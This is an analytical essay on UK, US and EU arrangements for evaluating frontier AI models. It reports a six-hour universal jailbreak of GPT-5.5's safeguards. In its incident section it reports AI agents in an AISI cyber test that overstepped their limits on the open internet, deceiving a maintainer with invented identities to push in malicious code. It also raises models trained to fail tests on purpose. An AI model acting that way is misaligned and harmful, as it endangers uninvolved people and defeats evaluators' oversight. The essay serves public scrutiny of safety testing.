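The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), but it has no more legal right to a company's evidence than METR does. The government set it up in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI can't block a release, and it says it does not seek to mandate requirements. The developer sets the capability threshold and decides what to do about the results.

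### How AISI gets models and tests them

AISI agrees access terms with each company separately, and these terms vary widely. Microsoft, for example, has signed a testing agreement with it, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on how to give outside testers secure access to models and found no common framework for granting or revoking it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time.

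AISI has better access to models than most outside evaluators. Companies allow it to switch off some of their safety filters, so it can measure what a model can do, not just what the filters let through.

AISI described its methods in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It uses question sets, agent tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. When the concern is an inexperienced attacker, it tries to write prompts as a novice would, and suggests taking them from recorded sessions with real novices. AI models grade many of the answers using experts' rubrics, and AISI calibrates these models against human graders. It also keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the ones it scores, because tuning a set-up on the scored tasks would exaggerate the model's ability.

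Companies rarely leave much time before a launch, so AISI piloted three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What AISI does | When it does this | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | At the start | A few days |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | The light tests suggest a relevant rise in capability | 1–2 weeks |
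| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | The standard tests show a big jump or something worrying | Several weeks |

This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but it relies most on the tests with the weakest elicitation. A weak first result like GPT-4 Turbo's on CyberSecEval 2 might not have led to further testing. AISI listed as an open question how often the light tests would miss a danger that the heavier ones would find.

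AISI shares its findings with the government and with the developer, which can then improve its safeguards. It also publishes some of them. In 2024, it wrote that the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. It had also begun to develop its own capability thresholds, and wanted to define in advance which test results would exceed them. That would answer the complaint that companies decide what their results mean only after seeing them. But AISI had no power to enforce any threshold it published.

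### Does AISI fit the idea of a boundary organization?

Jasanoff argued that scientists and officials negotiate the line between science and policy, which makes it unclear why the line ever stays in one place. In the late 1990s, the American political scientist David Guston suggested that some organisations keep it fairly stable by doing this negotiating as their everyday work. He called them boundary organizations. They produce things that both scientists and officials can use, involve people from both groups, and answer to each group separately.

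Guston's main example was the office that patents and licenses inventions made at the US National Institutes of Health. The office helped scientists turn discoveries into products, and politicians could count the patents and licences as evidence that public money was achieving something. Each group had its own reason to keep the office going, and the office could not neglect either for long.

AISI fits much of this description. Ministers can use its reports as warnings and researchers can use them as data, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Its machine-learning researchers work with the government's security experts. It is clearly accountable to ministers. It is less accountable to other scientists because, although they can criticise its published methods, they can't repeat a test on an unreleased model with the filters off.

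Guston's idea explains AISI's position between scientists and ministers much better than its relationship with companies, whose control over access mattered more in 2026. AISI doesn't answer to the companies, but it can't work without their models, so a developer that disliked a report could give it less time or less access to the next model. This hasn't stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome findings. In April 2026 it reported a serious weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, and by July it was testing a newer OpenAI model with some of the filters disabled.

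### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. When the government changed the name, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected that this removed bias from AISI's remit and could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

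AISI may have dropped less testing when it changed its name than this suggests. In 2024, it listed its priorities as misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Its description of the effects on society mentioned manipulation and bad advice but not bias. However, after the change, people worried about discrimination could no longer hope that AISI would take it up later. The International AI Safety Report has dropped the subject too.

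There are good reasons for a narrower remit. A government can contribute secret information about terrorists and hostile states that no university has, while academics can study bias in a public model without government help. But the word "security" makes the subject seem to belong to technical experts and intelligence agencies. It also makes bias seem political by comparison, though how much risk of a cyberattack the public should accept is just as political a question.

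### The GPT-5.5 evaluation

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the safeguards meant to keep the public from using that ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. It appeared to be only slightly worse at carrying out a cyberattack than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public.

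OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway, relying on safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous cyber requests except from users the company had vetted. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for these safeguards, which works across requests, not just for a single one.

OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the version it launched blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI had not been able to test that version properly, so it could not "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". Checking a fix means attacking the safeguards again in the exact form the public will use. To do this before launch, AISI depends on the developer for a working copy of that version and enough time to test it.

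Blocking the jailbreaks that testers have already found is a good start, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to find another. Suppose that a team of experts has the same chance of success in every hour it spends, and takes six hours on average to find a jailbreak. If OpenAI's changes had made the job ten times harder, the average would be 60 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the average is at least that long, the team would have to attack for *T* hours without success, where

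e^(−*T*/60) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 180 hours.

The original flaw took six hours to find, but ruling out another that is up to ten times harder to find would take 180 hours. Showing only that the safeguards were no worse than before would take 18 hours. These figures are rough, since one success after six hours is weak evidence of the average time, and a new team might have better ideas. But the check that AISI couldn't make was demanding rather than infeasible, since five experts who divided the work without duplicating each other could put in 180 hours in less than a week.

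Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release is a little too strong, as the article partly concedes. OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, so a jailbreak would not necessarily lead to an attack. AISI's work also helped, because OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI found the flaw. But OpenAI did not have to wait for AISI to check the changes. The FDA could have held up a drug in the same position until the company supplied the missing evidence.

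### The August 2026 incident

Three months later, AISI reported a failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how, in late July, AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took harmful action against real people and organisations.

The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the open internet, as a real attacker would have, and disabled the developers' filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. The agents also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

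AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Its figures imply the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures don't support a reliable rate for any model. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent. The clean results for the other five models aren't very reassuring either, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine.

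AISI acknowledged that it had contributed to the behaviour. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or not to deceive people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

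The report is more generous to AISI elsewhere. It says AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It also describes the behaviour as precisely what AISI exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation, but this evaluation wasn't well controlled. The agents reached real people, and AISI had no system to monitor the test as it ran, so it learned of the activity from a general security alert.

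The incident complicates the usual advice on elicitation, which is to allow open internet access and remove filters. Those conditions put people at risk who have no say in the test. AISI itself decided how much risk to them a better estimate of the model's capabilities justified, although that isn't a technical judgment.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, which was a serious drawback because models' cyber abilities were growing so quickly. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, which AISI described as a first phase.

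AISI also said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and on 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Most organisations do less after an embarrassing failure, and no regulator required AISI to do this. Agents in OpenAI's own tests had recently broken into Hugging Face, so AISI could accurately present its failure as part of a wider problem.

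The companies may now want more control over outside tests. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for them, including how it assesses requests to give its models internet access. That is reasonable after what happened, but a developer that can refuse internet access can also limit the capabilities AISI is able to elicit from its model. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it had refused for safety or to get a more favourable result.

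### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that an American official told Politico the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the policy applied "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

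Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. In April, by contrast, AISI had been the notable exception to Anthropic's policy of giving Mythos Preview only to American organisations.

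The American request has a reasonable defence. A government that learns of a new hacking ability wants to repair its own systems first, and each additional tester is another place a model could leak from. The United States also has its own classified test for hacking capability, under Executive Order 14409. But if American agencies finish shortly before the launch, AISI can only test the model after the public has it, too late to influence the safeguards used at release.

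On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies can again give AISI early access without defying the White House. The British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation, as Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The episode showed that AISI can lose its access even when the companies are willing to cooperate, because the US government can ask them to stop and AISI has no legal claim to access.

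### What AISI gains and loses by not regulating

Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can point to AISI's access. Companies give it unreleased models and let it turn off their filters, which they might resist if the same people could fine them or stop a launch. A developer dealing with a regulator would probably have its lawyers check every answer. AISI can also publish a tentative finding without having to defend it in court, and its researchers can spend their time improving tests instead of building legal cases. This may help with recruitment, and by 2024 AISI had one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. AISI is also open about its own mistakes, perhaps partly because no company could use them to challenge a ruling.

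Regulation can be a way to get access. Companies send the FDA enormous amounts of confidential data because they can't otherwise sell their drugs in the United States, the largest drug market in the world. Britain has much less to bargain with. If it demanded more than American developers were willing to give, they could release their models later in Britain, or not at all. An American prohibition on sharing models would put them in an even more awkward position. The case for a voluntary institute is therefore stronger for Britain than for the United States or the European Union.

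The main drawback is that AISI can't compel developers to cooperate, so it could not make OpenAI wait for a check of GPT-5.5's final safeguards. AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the government's work with developers on a 2025 AISI report as a way to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly. With GPT-5.5, AISI found a vulnerability but could not confirm that it had been fixed. AISI also can't stop people from treating its tests as assurances. When a developer truthfully announces that AISI tested its model, many readers will assume that AISI approved it, although AISI has said that its tests are not certificates.

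AISI loses some credibility with people who expect a government tester to protect them, because it cannot stop a model's release. If a model it had tested contributed to a serious attack, the public would probably blame AISI as well as the company, even though AISI could not have prevented the release.

AISI could reduce the problem without becoming a regulator. With each evaluation, it could publish which version of the model it tested, how long it had to test it, what it requested but did not receive, and whether it had checked the developer's fixes. METR already publishes some information of this kind about its own reviews. The government could also require any company that mentions AISI's testing in its publicity to include these details. Companies could still release a model with unchecked safeguards, but they could no longer use AISI's name to imply that the safeguards had been checked.

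## The US classified test for hacking capability

The US government's main test of models' hacking abilities is secret, whereas Britain's AISI publishes much of what it learns about those abilities. President Trump ordered the US test on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge, an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The NSA decides how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks for early access to it, though companies can officially refuse.

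### What section 3 requires

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a test and a framework for working with companies.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. Officials must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and they share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not otherwise define a covered model. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

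The framework is voluntary. It lets a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming in that time.

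Under its last clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on section 3, but the clause does not affect any powers they have under other laws, so it is narrower than a promise not to block models.

They used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The bureau had never before used its export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. It let a group of unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June, OpenAI also agreed to limit its newest models to partners the government had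 vetted.

### From the May draft to the August framework

Trump had been due to sign the order in May but pulled out at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly warned that a federal review could slow American companies down and might later become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the draft order.

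Section 3 hardly changed between the draft and the final order. The one important difference is that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The draft already included the clause on licensing.

Thirty days is still fairly generous for testing before release. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, and AISI's fullest tier of testing takes several weeks. But an evaluator who finds a problem in the fourth week has little time left to check the developer's fix.

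The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said the government had no obligation to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

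Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people the White House briefed on it. According to them, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

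The order's threshold covers any model above a fixed level of hacking ability, but under these criteria, whether a model counts as "state-of-the-art" depends on what its rivals can do. If leading models improve quickly, a model that would have alarmed the NSA in June could no longer be covered by December, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal.

The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing these models before release is especially valuable because developers can't recall them afterward and users can remove their safeguards. The exclusion makes some practical sense, because the leading open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. But it also exempts American companies that publish their weights.

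The NSA seems to want wider coverage. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### One official, two questions

How well a model can hack is a factual question, but deciding how much hacking ability should prompt government involvement is a matter of policy.

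The order leaves the NSA's director largely in charge of setting the threshold and, on one reading, of deciding which models have crossed it. After describing the test and the threshold, it says that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it refers only to where the threshold lies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also covering whether each model has crossed the threshold, and objects that this makes one official both "standards-setter and verifier". On the stricter reading, the order names nobody to judge individual models, but that job would still fall to the small group of agencies that built the test.

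The people the director must consult include the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's civilian measurement agency, helps design the test but is not among them.

Combining the roles would matter less if outsiders could see the results. Anthropic also combined them in its uplift trial, but it published both the threshold and the result, so critics could dispute each. Suppose a model completes 60% of the NSA's test tasks, and the government does not treat it as covered. Critics who knew both numbers could complain that officials had broken their own rule if the threshold was 50%, or argue that the threshold was too high if it was 70%. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the model escaped coverage because it was weak, because the threshold was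 lenient, or because officials did the developer a favour.

The Red Book's best argument for default assumptions was that an agency sets them before it knows which chemical comes next. The NSA may well set its threshold in advance too, but it can't prove this to the public while the threshold stays secret. It could give a dated copy to the congressional intelligence committees before each evaluation. This would reveal nothing to an attacker, and the committees could later check whether the NSA had changed the threshold to suit a particular company.

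### The case for secrecy

Keeping the test's tasks secret helps ensure that the score measures hacking ability. Published tasks end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score higher than it otherwise would. A developer that wanted to avoid government review could also train a model to fail the published tasks while keeping its skill at similar ones.

Publishing realistic tasks could also help attackers. A good cyber test might copy a real power company's network or use a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and the choice of tasks would show which attacks the NSA fears most. The NSA can build better tests than a university partly because it knows things about foreign hackers that it can't publish.

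The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold might stop just short of it, or weaken its elicitation so that a model appeared to fall short. But large developers could probably work it out anyway. Suppose a company's own test tracks the NSA's closely on a scale from 0 to 100, and officials tell the company only whether each version of a model is covered. Each answer about a well-chosen version can halve the possible range, so five answers would narrow it from 100 points to about 3. Real tests would match less closely, and companies may not get to ask so often. Even so, secrecy hides the threshold better from the public and new companies than from developers who submit models regularly.

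The unpublished framework has a similar effect, because a start-up can't prepare for rules that only its larger competitors have read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, addresses the argument for secrecy in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) by comparing AI tests to cryptography. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them because NIST chose them through an open process in which anyone could look for weaknesses.

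The comparison is only partly sound. A cipher can stay secure when its design is public because its security depends on a secret key, which users can change. A fixed set of test tasks has no key, so publishing the tasks makes them unusable for later tests. But the NSA could publish how it designs tasks, elicits models' abilities and grades their attempts, while continuing to write new tasks that nobody outside the agency has seen. Schools do this when they publish a syllabus and old exam papers but not next year's questions.

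### The published alternative: CAISI and DeepSeek

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. A recent NIST notice refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards", which suggests the name is changing again. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. According to ExecutiveGov, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

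In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. Some of these were public and others were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers instead of using the company's service. The main results were:

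| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions |
| Plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, American models with 8% |
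| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best |
| Misleading Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

In a statement issued with the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The second claim is a policy judgment, and a company that wanted a cheap model to run on its own computers could accept every number in the table and still disagree with it.

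The jailbreak comparison may partly reflect how the companies distribute their models. A downloaded model has only the safeguards in its weights, whereas a company that hosts its own model can add filters around it. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss was also available to download, so it was the fairest match for DeepSeek on security. The ratio of 12, like Anthropic's uplift ratio, is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A government also makes a political choice when it decides to evaluate a foreign rival's model and measure how often the model repeats the rival government's propaganda.

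Readers can make these objections because CAISI published its method and its numbers. They can reject Lutnick's conclusion and still accept the finding about hijacking, which is useful to anyone thinking of building an agent with a DeepSeek model. If the NSA's director announced that a classified test had found a model dangerous, the public would have no method or numbers to check.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials behind the ban, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI was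 already doing.

Members of both parties objected. The office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, called for CAISI to resume publishing. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the ban and complained that CAISI still had no permanent director. *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) also cites a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AISI, which found that the safeguards of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

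The ban seems to have been partial or temporary, because NIST's website has since listed CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But if CAISI can publish freely only about Chinese models, Americans will learn more from their government about the weaknesses of foreign models than about those of the models most of them use.

### Outside assessors and a public tier

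The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, proposes keeping the test secret but having the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with the right expertise, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital or bank could find out whether it qualifies.

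This would be a clear improvement, because a second team could notice weak elicitation or a grading error. It resembles the independent scientific review that the Red Book recommended for major risk assessments. But the centres depend for much of their work on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to resist pressure from OpenAI, but would find it harder to tell the NSA's director that the threshold was wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors report to its committees as well as to the agencies.

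The proposal also adds time to a review that lasts at most 30 days. The federation considers the extra time and expense manageable. Assessors could save time by checking the test itself once or twice a year and examining only a sample of individual decisions.

Taylor wants CAISI to publish a public tier of tests alongside the classified one. The public tests would start with biological defence, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic media. Federal agencies could then require companies that sell them AI to show what they checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results are. The government has long done something similar for cryptographic products, which created a market for trustworthy ones.

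Buyers would benefit from such a tier, and it would give CAISI a clear job. But Taylor's first three subjects do not include hacking, so the tier would not show whether the NSA had judged a model correctly. A few public cyber tests would be more useful for checking the NSA's judgment. If a model did very well on them but the government did not treat it as covered, Congress would know to ask why. Taylor also runs a verifiable-AI company, which could gain from rules that require verification, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

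### A licence in practice?

Critics on both the left and the right argue that the scheme is a licensing system despite the clause ruling one out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (FAI, 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made the same argument in June, citing the restrictions on Fable and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

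Their best evidence is the directive to Anthropic. A company that declines to join the framework now knows that the government can take its newest model off the market in an afternoon, so it can see the advantage of cooperating without an explicit threat. The request that AISI wait until American agencies had tested new models also suggests that the companies treat the government's wishes as more than advice.

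However, both of the June interventions came before the framework existed, so they show what the government can do outside it, not that officials use the 30-day review to approve or refuse releases. The law also favors a company that refuses to cooperate. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and that courts would soon block an attempt. But a lawsuit could take months, and a company about to go public has strong reasons to avoid one.

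If the critics are right, the companies have the burdens of a licence without its protections. When the FDA rejects a drug, its maker can read the legal standard, demand reasons and appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* draws a similar comparison with drugs, vehicles and environmental permits, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts can review. If officials use a private meeting to discourage an AI developer from releasing a model, the developer has no formal decision to challenge. An openly compulsory system, set up by Congress, would give the government more formal power but probably make it easier to hold to account.

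### The suit for disclosure

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four federal bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmarks or threshold. Its lawyers argued in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that only the benchmarking was meant to be classified, and asked for the records by the end of September.

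On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. It had to describe each one, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

| Record | Pages | Date | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, privileged advice |
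| Draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cyber law, business secrets |

Officials were already clearing partners for early access five weeks before they completed the framework. The first reason for withholding the framework, the national security exemption, also seems to conflict with the White House official's remark in August. The exemption applies only to classified information, but the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it later, or the official may have been wrong.

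Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November, and the framework remains unpublished. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord" that appears to be separate from the framework, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors would examine the companies and could catch some of the same dangers as the NSA, but they would not oversee the NSA.

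Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the test and the threshold would stay secret. The public would learn who reviews a model, who gets it early and what law allows this. That information wouldn't help a developer train a model to beat the test or help a criminal learn to hack, so the government's best arguments for secrecy don't apply to it.

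## The European Union's legal duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable AI models to evaluate them for dangers, and a regulator can fine a company or make it recall a model. The Act is public, whereas the US framework remains secret. But the Act lets companies choose their own tests and, to a large extent, decide how much risk is acceptable.

The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models based on factors such as their size and number of users. Like the default assumptions the Red Book recommended, this presumption applies before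 anyone has seen a test result, and it determines who has to run the tests. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but a company can count it without testing the model.

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't name any tests. When lawmakers adopted it in 2024, few standardised protocols existed, so providers needed more specific instructions.

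### The steps in the Code of Practice

Those instructions are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, and most relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

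The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that follows it has to:

1. Write a framework for assessing and managing risks.
2. Identify the risks of each model. The chapter names four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk through state-of-the-art evaluations, scenarios of how harm could come about, and an estimate of the risk.
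4. Compare the results with risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable.
5. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report before putting the model on the market.
6. Reassess the framework at least every 12 months, as the law firm BCLP explains.

The chapter addresses some common weaknesses of evaluations. Evaluators have to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and providers have to allow a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Providers also normally need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. If few people count as qualified, that second exception could apply to most providers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators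 of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who should qualify.

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, risk tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable uplift would probably have qualified. Providers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, so the Code would not have settled whether 2.8 was too high. CSET considers it critical that they decide beforehand, so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release is near. But a company can still rewrite its framework between models. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. In the EU, a regulator can now demand the documents behind such a change.

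### What the AI Office can contest

The provider makes the first judgment at every step, but the AI Office can challenge some of these judgments more easily than others.

| Step | What the provider decides | What the AI Office can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Which risks to examine beyond the four in the Code | Whether it overlooked a serious one |
| Tests | Which tasks, tools and elicitation methods to use | Whether they were state of the art; the AI Office can also run its own tests |
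| Estimate | How test results relate to harm | The evidence and assumptions |
| Acceptable risk | Where the tiers lie | Whether the provider has justified them |
| Release | Whether and when to release | Nothing in advance, since the provider needs no permit; afterwards, it can seek restrictions or a recall |

The AI Office can most easily dispute a company's tests, because it can obtain the model and test it again. Disputing how much risk a company accepts is harder, because the EU has published no limit to compare the company's risk tiers with. Officials would have to argue that the company had failed to justify its choice, and the company could reply that nobody had told it what would be good enough.

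Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. Anderljung was later one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter, but the chapter leaves the thresholds to companies. Agreeing on a limit would have been hard because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. But the EU could have required companies to express their tiers in comparable terms, so that officials could see which company accepted the most risk.

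### The AI Office's powers and their first use

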